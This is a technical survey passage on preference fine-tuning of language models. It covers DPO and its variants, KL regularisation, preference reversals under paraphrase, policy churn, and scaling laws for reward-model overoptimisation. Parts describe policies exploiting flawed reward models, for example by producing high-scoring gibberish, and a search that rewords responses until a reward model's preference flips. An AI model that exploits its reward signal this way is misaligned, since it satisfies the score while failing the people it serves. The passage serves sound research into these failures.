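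Neither loss controls how likely the two responses are in absolute terms. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) observe in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that Δ stays the same if the policy multiplies the probabilities of both responses by the same number. For example, suppose the reference gives A and B 10% each. A policy that gives A 1% and B 0.0067% meets the IPO target of 5, although A is a tenth as likely as before and 19% of the total probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. A loss calculated only from pairs leaves out that movement, which the KL penalty in the original objective would count.

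Fisch and colleagues prove that this can happen in DPO even at the optimum. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy is flexible enough to adjust each response's probability separately. The loss then reaches its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has a probability above zero, however small. Almost all the probability can therefore end up on text that appears nowhere in the data. These assumptions are fairly realistic, since real datasets often have one label per pair and the policies have billions of parameters.

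They also analyse a toy policy that ignores word order. If the preferred and rejected answers share most of their words, DPO training lowers the probability of the preferred answer and raises the probability of a string that repeats whichever word most distinguishes it from the rejected one.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether training on pairs damages unrelated abilities. They first fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on data for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, or on data for two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. They then trained it on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpful and harmless dialogue. Their own method, maximum preference optimisation (MPO), replaces the KL penalty with further training on the data used for the earlier fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

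| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| MATH | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |

These results date from early 2024 and come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, with no search over the regularisation strength. MPO also had extra training on the relevant data, which probably explains why two of its scores rose above the starting point. The comparison between DPO and IPO is more informative. IPO lost slightly less than DPO on HellaSwag and slightly more on both sets of mathematics problems, so IPO's finite target for each pair did little to preserve abilities that the pairs don't cover.

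### Putting a regulariser back

One way to repair DPO is to bring back the separate reward model. In reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues propose, a developer first trains a reward model on the comparisons and then trains the policy until its implicit margin, βΔ, matches the reward model's. The loss for a pair is

( r(x, a) − r(x, b) − βΔ )²

A reward model's scores are finite, so the target is too, and unlike IPO's it can differ from pair to pair. (IPO corresponds to a reward model that gives every preferred response the same lead.) The policy does not have to generate text during training, which keeps the method nearly as simple as DPO. But if the reward model's margins are too wide, the policy learns them too. Fisch and colleagues therefore also tried an ensemble of five reward models. On each small batch of examples, this version trains the policy towards whichever of the five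 it matches best, and adds a KL term that discourages the policy from dropping responses the reference would give.

They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. To have a known standard of quality, they used a separate model to relabel all the comparisons and later judge the results. They chose training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. In the data as a whole, it won 61% of the comparisons in which the lengths differed clearly. When the longer summary won no more than half of the training comparisons, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. However, they had trained the ensemble's five members on subsets chosen to have different length biases, so this result depended on knowing which bias to expect.

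On comparisons with no added bias, distillation did only slightly better than DPO. Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared each trained policy's answers to requests for help with the starting policy's. It preferred the trained policy's answers 64.2% of the time for DPO, 65.6% for distillation with one reward model and 65.8% for distillation with the ensemble. Fisch and colleagues also tried adding the KL term to DPO without a reward model. In their analysis this makes the optimum finite, but it brought no benefit over the distillation methods. The advantage of distillation on biased data therefore seems to come from the reward model's better estimates as well as from the finite target.

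Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, look for the missing regulariser inside the DPO loss. They split the loss into a part that raises the probability of responses that win and lowers that of responses that lose, and a part that holds the policy near the reference. For a single pair, the split is

−ln σ(βΔ) = −βΔ/2 + KL( fair coin, coin that lands heads with probability σ(βΔ) ) + ln 2

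The first term pushes βΔ up with a constant force of 1/2. The KL term pushes it back down with a force of σ(βΔ) − 1/2, which approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so the margin grows without limit. Changing β doesn't prevent this, because β appears only in the product βΔ, but giving the KL term a larger weight α does. With α = 2, the forces balance when σ(βΔ) is 0.75, so a single label implies a 75% preference instead of certainty.

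The KL term doesn't use the labels, so in principle it can cover every possible response. The usual DPO loss calculates it only for the labelled pairs, and Guo and colleagues blame this simplification for the loss of control over absolute probabilities. Their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), approximately restores the full term by treating all responses outside the data as a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled responses. If the labelled responses lose probability, the hyper response gains it, and the penalty rises. This fixes the combined probability of the unseen responses, but not how it is divided among them.

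Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. With DPO at β = 0.1, answers became much longer during training and their win rate fell sharply. With PRO, length and win rate both stayed close to their values at the first check. They also trained Mistral-7B on a larger dataset, UltraFeedback, and reported each method's best result over several values of β. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, PRO's length-corrected win rate for pairwise data was 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO. Without the correction, DPO was slightly ahead, with 19.8% to PRO's 19.6%. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2.

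In their most relevant experiment, they labelled individual responses as desired or undesired, then made the data very one-sided by discarding 99% of the desired ones. With the β that had worked best on the full data, PRO's win rate was only 5.6%, and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β by a factor of ten and then a hundred did not solve the problem. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% PRO achieved with all the data. These labels were not pairwise, but the result fits the calculation for a single pair, in which only α changes the balance between the pull and the resistance.

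### Comparisons of the losses in 2026

DPO has many variants, whose inventors tested them on different models and data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants using the same code, data and 1.5-billion-parameter model, running each method five times. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly more accurate than DPO on GSM8K. Only SimPO, which drops the reference policy and adjusts for length, was significantly less accurate, scoring 11.5 percentage points lower.

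The study measured accuracy on mathematics problems, and its preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at similar problems. Answers to these problems are right or wrong, so a single label can be good evidence, unlike one labeller's taste in summaries. Li kept β at 0.1 throughout and did not measure how far each policy moved from the reference. The result is therefore stronger evidence against general claims of better performance than against the narrower claim that IPO and its successors limit overconfidence.

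IPO's advantage also depended on model size. IPO scored 34.5% against DPO's 34.0% with 0.5 billion parameters, and 52.2% against 49.1% with 1.5 billion. With 7 billion parameters, where Li trained only a small set of added weights, DPO scored higher, with 83.9% against IPO's 81.4%.

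## Why similar states can end up with opposite preferences

People who ask the same question in slightly different words usually want the same answer, but a policy trained on comparisons can favour one response under one wording and a different response under the other. This can happen because the learned reward differs between the two wordings, or because training on one prompt also changes the policy's behaviour on others. The KL penalty limits how strongly the policy acts on such differences, but it doesn't remove them.

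### Two wordings of one question

Suppose one user asks "How do I get coffee out of a cotton shirt?" and another asks "What removes coffee from a cotton shirt?" Response A recommends vinegar and response B recommends baking soda. The reference policy gives each response 50% probability under both wordings. The reward model's margin for A over B is +0.1 under the first wording and −0.1 under the second. In the Bradley–Terry model, these margins mean that 52% of people would prefer A under the first wording and 48% under the second, so the reward model rates the two responses as nearly equal in both cases.

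Because the reference probabilities are equal, the reweighting formula gives A a probability of σ(margin/β):

| β | P(A), first wording | P(A), second wording | KL from the reference, per prompt | Chance that the two users get different responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.001 nats | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.11 nats | 61% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 0.33 nats | 79% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 3% | 0.54 nats | 93% |

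At β = 1, the policy is about as undecided as the reward model. At β = 0.05, it strongly prefers opposite answers under the two wordings. The last column assumes that the policy samples each answer independently. Even an undecided policy gives the two users different answers half the time, but only by chance. With a small β, the wording largely determines the answer. If the policy chose A 88% of the time under both wordings, the two users would get different answers only 21% of the time.

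For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues chose values in this range, 0.1 and 0.03. On their reward scale, the two margins differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The example is still simplified, since it has only two responses and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

With two responses, changing the margin by d changes a response's probability by at most d/(4β). Here d is 0.2, so the limit is 5 percentage points at β = 1. At β = 0.05 the limit is 100 points, which is no restriction. Without a penalty, the sign of the margin alone decides the choice, so even a tiny change in the margin can reverse it.

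*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this kind of jump in general. When several actions tie or nearly tie for the highest value, a tiny change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to another. Xu studies changes to the reward function, whereas here a single reward function scores two prompts differently, but the arithmetic is the same. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus makes the policy change continuously with the reward, though it also makes the policy somewhat less optimal. This result applies when the reference is uniform, as in the coffee example, because the KL penalty then equals an entropy bonus apart from a constant. But the policy can still change sharply when β is small, as the d/(4β) limit shows.

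Similar states are most likely to end up with opposite preferences when the two options are nearly tied. If the margins were 3.1 and 2.9, they would still differ by 0.2, but the policy at β = 0.05 would choose A almost every time under both wordings.

### How often rewording reverses a reward model's preference

Rewording quite often reverses the preferences of reward models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. It altered the test's examples in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as adding typing errors or having a language model paraphrase the prompt and both responses. Accuracy fell substantially across the ten leading reward models tested and across the alterations, sometimes to below the level of random guessing.

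One cause is reliance on format. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, which suggests that the reward model was relying partly on the format.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own. One had a standard training loss. For the other, they added a term that penalises different scores for a response y and its paraphrase ỹ:

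α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

The table gives accuracy on the original examples in per cent, and the drops in percentage points:

| Category | Original accuracy, standard / with added term | Drop under paraphrase, standard / with added term | Drop under all alterations, standard / with added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 15.3 / 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 / 66.4 | 6.6 / 6.4 | 16.6 / 8.7 |
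| Safety | 84.6 / 78.9 | 11.8 / 3.9 | 9.2 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 84.9 | 4.9 / 5.5 | 20.7 / 15.8 |

Ordinary paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. Its preference reversed more often than these figures suggest, because a reversal that corrects a wrong ranking raises accuracy. The added term made the reward model more robust overall, but it reduced accuracy on the original examples and barely helped with paraphrases in two of the four categories.

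Unlike the KL penalty, this term compares similar inputs directly. But it compares two versions of a response, whereas the coffee example has two versions of a prompt. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing prompts during training, but this worked less well in early experiments.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for paraphrases that reverse a reward model's preference between two responses. The search finds the five words or word fragments in each response that most affect the score, has GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning or the prompt, and repeats this until the preference reverses, up to 15 times. On pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data that the model had originally ranked correctly, the search reversed 41.0% of preferences for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. It reversed 37.8% for a smaller model from the same series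 and 53.2% for Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety.

A cruder method appended a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. It reversed 36.0%, 33.1% and 76.0% of preferences for the same three models.

The search rates measure how often a harmful paraphrase exists within a few edits, and random rewording would find one less often. They still matter for training because reinforcement learning is also a kind of search. The policy produces many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including any that score highly because of their phrasing.

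The benchmark in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is the closest match to the coffee example because it keeps the responses fixed and rewords only the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response has a prompt that it suits best, written in three wordings. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use in a community workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li recorded how often a reward model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings.

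Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model of the usual kind that outputs a score, ranked the four responses in the same order across all wordings 58% of the time. Random rankings would agree about 0.2% of the time. Many of the changes in the other 42% of cases may be minor, such as a swap between the two worst responses. If the six pairs of responses changed order independently, a 9% chance of a change in each pair would be enough to produce that 42%.

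Large language models acting as judges were less consistent. When they wrote out a full ranking, Qwen3-235B kept the same order 16% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 10%. When they scored each response separately, the figures rose to 40% and 42%. Language models wrote the prompts and paraphrases, and Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the items by hand. Zhou and Li didn't train policies on any of these rewards.

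We can't tell from rankings alone how much a trained policy would change, because that depends on the size of the margins relative to β. At β = 1, a reversal from +0.1 to −0.1 hardly matters, but one from +2 to −2 still produces the 88/12 split.

A small change in wording can change the right answer, so forcing similar prompts to have the same preferences would not be a good solution. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, give the example of asking for the primary colours in subtractive and additive colour models. The right answer is cyan, magenta and yellow for the subtractive model, and red, green and blue for the additive model.

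Shen and colleagues gave reward models built on LLaMA-7B such pairs of similar prompts, and the models scored the right response above the response to the other prompt only 53.6% of the time. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on a sample of 100, chose correctly about 83% of the time. These are old, small models, but the result shows the opposite error, in which a reward model misses a difference that matters. Policies trained with a reward model that did better on this test gave more useful responses, but the researchers did not measure whether the policies became more consistent across prompts.

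### Training on one prompt changes the others

The reweighting formula assumes that the policy can set its probabilities in each state independently. A neural network can't do this, because it uses the same parameters for every state. Even if the reward model scored both wordings identically, training could still make the policy respond to them differently.

In a toy policy, the log-odds for A over B are a weighted sum of two features of the prompt. The first wording of the coffee question has features (1, 0.1) and the second has (1, −0.1). Both weights start at zero, so A and B are equally likely under both wordings. Training on an unrelated third prompt, with features (0, 1), then raises the second weight to 20. The log-odds become +2 for the first wording and −2 for the second, so the probability of A rises to 88% under the first and falls to 12% under the second, although nobody compared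 any responses to the coffee question.

The log-odds on the third prompt are now 20. Labels that all favour the same response can produce a value this extreme, because their best-fitting margin is infinite. An overconfident update in one state can therefore create opposite preferences in two others.

Shared parameters usually help similar prompts agree. If we train the toy policy on the first wording, the second wording's log-odds move in the same direction and 98% as far. The two wordings can end up with opposite preferences when updates act on the small difference between them.

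Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the general rule. To a first approximation, when training pushes the output in state s, the output in another state s′ changes by

step size × overlap between the gradients at s and s′ × push at s

The gradient at a state lists how sensitive the output there is to each parameter, and the overlap between two states is the inner product of their gradients. Tang and Berseth use "churn" for changes in a network's outputs on inputs outside the batch it was just trained on.

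In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured churn in value-based agents that learn to play Atari games. In these agents, a network estimates the value of each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. In a typical run, a single update changed the chosen action in about 10% of states. The averages were about 9% for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

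Much of this change does not improve the policy. In the game Pong, the chosen action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's performance had levelled off. Schaul and colleagues found that churn stayed high when they fixed the training data, and when they replaced the moving targets for the value estimates with observed returns. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear model, though it also fell when they used a learning method that widens the gap between the best action and the runner-up. These results suggest that updates to a deep network's shared parameters often reorder actions that are nearly tied.

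Churn can also be useful because it makes agents try different actions. In many games, agents learned well without deliberately random moves. When the researchers removed both the random moves and the churn in the agents' behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

Tang and Berseth extended the analysis to actor-critic agents, which train a separate policy network alongside the value network, and to PPO. PPO clips its updates to keep action probabilities close to their previous values, but the clipping applies only to states in the current batch. An update can push the policy past the limit in other states, including ones it was trained on earlier.

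Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and penalises how much the network's outputs on them have changed since the previous update. For policies that output probabilities, it measures the change by KL divergence. On simulated walking robots, with networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised PPO's final score from 3,014 to 4,917 on one task and from 2,998 to 4,831 on another. It also helped in most tests on fixed datasets, but in one large maze, the version that penalises policy changes scored 26.7, compared with 30.3 without the penalty.

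CHAIN compares each state's output with the earlier output for the same state. In the toy example, if both wordings had been in the second batch, CHAIN would have resisted the drift under each, but it would not have compared their outputs with each other.

Both studies concern agents that learn from rewards in games, simulators or recorded tasks, not from preferences. The mechanism should apply to any neural network with shared parameters. For example, Schaul and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times during training. However, the 10% figure probably doesn't carry over to language models, because it includes every change in the top action, even when two actions are almost tied. A language model usually samples its responses, so a small change in a near-tie alters its behaviour only slightly. Preference training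 also starts from a pretrained network.

### The penalty acts on each state separately

The KL penalty is an average of separate divergences, one for each prompt, as defined in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). No term involves two prompts, so the penalty does not compare the policy's behaviour across states. In the coffee example, the divergence is 0.33 nats per prompt whether a policy gives A a probability of 88% under both wordings or 88% under one and 12% under the other. The two policies therefore have the same penalty at any β.

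Any consistency the penalty preserves therefore comes from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 90% under both wordings, and the margins are still +0.1 and −0.1. At β = 0.05, the best policy gives A a probability of 98.5% under the first wording and 55% under the second, so A is still the more likely choice under both. The preference under the second wording reverses only when β falls below about 0.046. At β = 0.03, the probabilities are 99.6% and 24%.

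The penalty also preserves the reference's inconsistencies. Suppose that the reference gives A a probability of 80% under the first wording and 20% under the second, while the reward model scores A 0.1 higher than the alternative both times. At β = 1, the best policy gives A 82% and 22%, close to the reference. At β = 0.05, it gives A 97% and 65%, so it favours A under both wordings. Weakening the penalty makes the policy more consistent in this case because the reward is more consistent than the reference. This could matter in practice because, as Wu and colleagues note, language models are sensitive to small changes in their input.

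The penalty can also reduce the side effects of shared parameters by limiting the update that causes them. In the toy example, if the penalty had held the log-odds on the third prompt to 2, the two wordings would have ended at 55% and 45%. The penalty acts directly on the two wordings only if they are among the training prompts, because training averages the penalty over those prompts alone.

### Staying close to the reference or to the previous policy

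RLHF usually penalises KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. Some algorithms, including CHAIN, instead penalise divergence from the policy before the latest update, which limits how fast the policy changes but doesn't by itself limit how far it eventually moves.

With margins of +0.1 and −0.1 again and β = 1, the best policy under a fixed reference has probabilities of 52% and 48%, however long training continues. If the penalty instead measures distance from the policy just before each update, every update multiplies the odds by exp(0.1) under the first wording and by exp(−0.1) under the second. The first update gives the same 52% and 48%, but the probabilities are 88% and 12% after 20 updates, and above 99.99% and below 0.01% after 100, so small updates add up to almost completely opposite preferences.

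Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combine a penalty of this kind with an entropy bonus in KLENT, an algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself. At each update, KLENT maximises

average value of the new policy's actions − β · KL(new policy, current policy) + α · entropy of the new policy

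For two actions whose values differ by m, the best new policy has log-odds of

( m + β · current log-odds ) / ( α + β )

Without the entropy bonus (α = 0), the log-odds grow by m/β at every update and never settle. With the bonus, they settle at m/α. The weight of the KL penalty, β, affects how quickly they approach that value but not the value itself. Ota and colleagues prove that KLENT converges to the corresponding entropy-regularised policy in games of finite length.

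They tested the two terms on five board games, with α = 0.03 and β = 0.1. Removing the KL penalty weakened play, particularly in 9×9 Go, where the average KL divergence between the new and current policies was also larger, meaning that the policy changed more with each update. Removing the entropy bonus worsened results in all five games. In Animal Shogi, a small version of Japanese chess, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined, while the policy's entropy fell almost to zero. As the formula predicts, the KL penalty towards the current policy did not stop the policy from becoming nearly deterministic.

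The experiment supports gradual updates, but it involved no human preferences, and a fixed reference could have different effects. Ota and colleagues measured win rates and the size of policy changes, so their results don't show whether the policy made the same choice in similar positions.

### The link to consistency across prompts

One could test directly whether the KL penalty makes a policy more consistent by training the same language model on the same comparisons with several values of β, including zero, and then measuring its preferences under different wordings of each prompt. The test should compare the probabilities of fixed responses, because sampled answers can differ by chance. We know of no published experiment that does this, so the claim that a weaker penalty makes a policy's preferences reverse more often across similar prompts is an inference from the formula and from reversals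 measured in reward models.

The closest experiment is in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), which trains models that look up documents before answering. The reward is higher when a model gives similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. In principle, a model could maximise this reward by giving trivial or wrong answers that always agree, so the method includes a KL penalty to reduce that risk.

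On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, training for agreement alone did not cause such a collapse and even improved accuracy. With β = 0.05, the answers agreed more in meaning than in wording. In a collapse, the answers would become more alike in wording while agreement in meaning and accuracy fell. But the reward compares answers across paraphrases, so we can't attribute the gain in consistency to the KL penalty.

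## What happens when the penalty is weakened or removed

Without the KL penalty, training can turn a fluent language model into one that writes nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a simplified version of their cheerful-continuation task. They trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its log-odds that a text was positive as the reward. They then trained a policy with no penalty and printed two continuations for each of three book passages. All six were "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's average reward was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability, by the classifier's estimate, that a text is positive.

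Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the samples more varied, but they were still gibberish (all of them contained the phrase "Love this ride instantly") and scored just as highly. The KL penalty also favours text the reference model would write, and this part evidently keeps the text readable.

The classifier was the true reward in this experiment and didn't measure coherence, so this failure has little to do with scarce comparisons. Researchers need a separate standard of quality to find out how far they can safely optimise a policy against a reward learned from limited data.

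### How true reward rises and then falls

Overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to collect from people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward, as a stand-in for true human preference. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward, and set 10% aside for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimised GPT-3 policies against them. They could then calculate both the learned reward and the gold reward at every stage.

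The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest learned score. It leaves the network unchanged, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about potholes, had a good gold score again. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of responses increased.

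For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gold reward is measured from the starting policy's average, in standard deviations. For best-of-n the curve was d · (a − b · d), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small divergences.

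The peak follows from the slope of the curve, a − b · ln d − b. This is zero when

ln d = a/b − 1

At that point the gold reward is b · d. The whole gain has disappeared by the time ln d reaches a/b, where d is e times as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. The table shows two curves with invented constants, both with a = 0.6:

| KL from the starting policy | Gold reward, b = 0.2 | Gold reward, b = 0.15 |
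|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| 20 nats | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| 55 nats | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| 150 nats | 1.21 | 2.75 |
| 400 nats | 0.02 | 3.01 |

Reducing b by a quarter moves the peak from about 55 nats to about 400. In the reinforcement-learning runs, b fell steadily as the reward models grew, while a stayed nearly the same. A divergence that is safe for one reward model can therefore be far too large for a slightly worse one. The size of the policy mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

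More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance, which corresponds to a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average test loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

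Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the learned score isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response whose learned score is 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average, and one with a lead of 4 has an expected gold lead of 2. The policy's gold score would therefore still rise, but by less than its learned score.

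### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement-learning runs except one set, in which they tried several penalty coefficients (β) with a policy and reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same for every β they tried. A larger β made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected gold reward in the same way as stopping an unpenalised run early.

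At a given divergence, the penalty increased the learned reward but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider with the penalty than without it. The reweighting formula predicts the increase in learned reward, because the best policy under the penalty has the highest average learned reward of any policy at its divergence. A policy that beat it at the same divergence would score higher on the penalised objective.

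Early stopping can still be valuable. On the first curve in the table, the gain is 1.48 with early stopping and almost zero without it. But the penalty stops the policy near the peak only if the developer chooses β well, and ordinary RLHF has no gold reward to show where the peak is.

Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of the divergence, even when β is zero. They found that this indirect limit led to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but did not know why. Their gold model rated overall quality, so incoherent text would presumably have scored badly. The review classifier did not check for this, and there the penalty made an obvious difference.

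They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage and the same constants throughout, the final gold reward increases by b · d · ln k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the distances add up from one stage to the next.

### The same curve in direct methods

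Policies trained with DPO can overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold reward.

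For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model reached much higher divergences and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other methods did at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. These results from an actual language task support the argument for IPO's finite target.

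Endless growth of the margins is probably only part of the problem, because SLiC performed much like DPO even though it doesn't drive the margin to infinity. SLiC's loss for a pair is max(0, 1 − βΔ), where Δ is how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred response. Once βΔ reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer contributes to the update. One difference between SLiC and IPO is that IPO also reduces margins that overshoot its target.

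Rafailov and colleagues also observed the drift that Fisch and colleagues had predicted for DPO, towards responses that had never been compared. In a small artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-n, which is quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

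The usual training statistics were of little use in predicting the decline. Among models of the same size, how often the policy's implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher had no clear relation to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues also found that response length explained more of the policy's log-ratio to the reference in small models and in models with a stronger penalty. They suggest that a more constrained policy relies more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimisation.

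### How much movement the comparisons can support

If overoptimisation comes from limited data, developers with more comparisons should be able to let the policy move further from the reference policy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculated how much further. They assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the reference policy chooses among responses without regard to their rewards. Under these assumptions, two limits apply to any policy that is trained on M comparisons and moves K nats from the reference.

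The KL divergence sets the first limit on how much a policy can gain. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by m, while keeping its standard deviation s fixed, produces a divergence of m²/(2s²) nats. A policy limited to K nats can therefore gain s · √(2K), and Aouad and colleagues prove that it can't gain more.

The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable for a given prompt, the policy has information about roughly 2pM suitable ones. The best of N normal draws is about s · √(2 ln N) above the average. For responses that nobody compared, the policy can expect only the average reward. Together, the two limits give

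gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence brings no further gain. With p = 1%, the logarithm is 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons, 7.6 for 100,000 and 9.9 for a million. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on useful divergence by only 4.6 nats, and the maximum gain by about a third, from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. Adding realistic noise to the labels doesn't change this upper limit.

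Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same general form, but with ln(p√(2M)) in place of the larger logarithm. For very large datasets, the upper limit is at most about 1.4 times this guaranteed gain. For a million comparisons and p = 1%, the gap is wider, because the larger logarithm is 9.9 and the smaller is 2.6. Since nobody knows p for a real dataset either, the theory shows how the KL budget should grow with the data but not what it should be.

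Their proof also helps explain a falling gold reward. It uses a reward model that scores each response at its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. The average learned reward of any policy trained on these scores equals its expected gold reward, so raising one raises the other. Under these assumptions, a policy's gold reward can fall while its learned reward rises only if the reward model is overconfident about the responses that the policy is moving towards, scoring them too highly.

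To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts from a 4-billion-parameter language model and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each trained model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling achieved on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats).

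They fitted four curves to ten of the smallest reward models, each trained on a different number of comparisons. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains:

| Gain grows in proportion to | R², labels without noise | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

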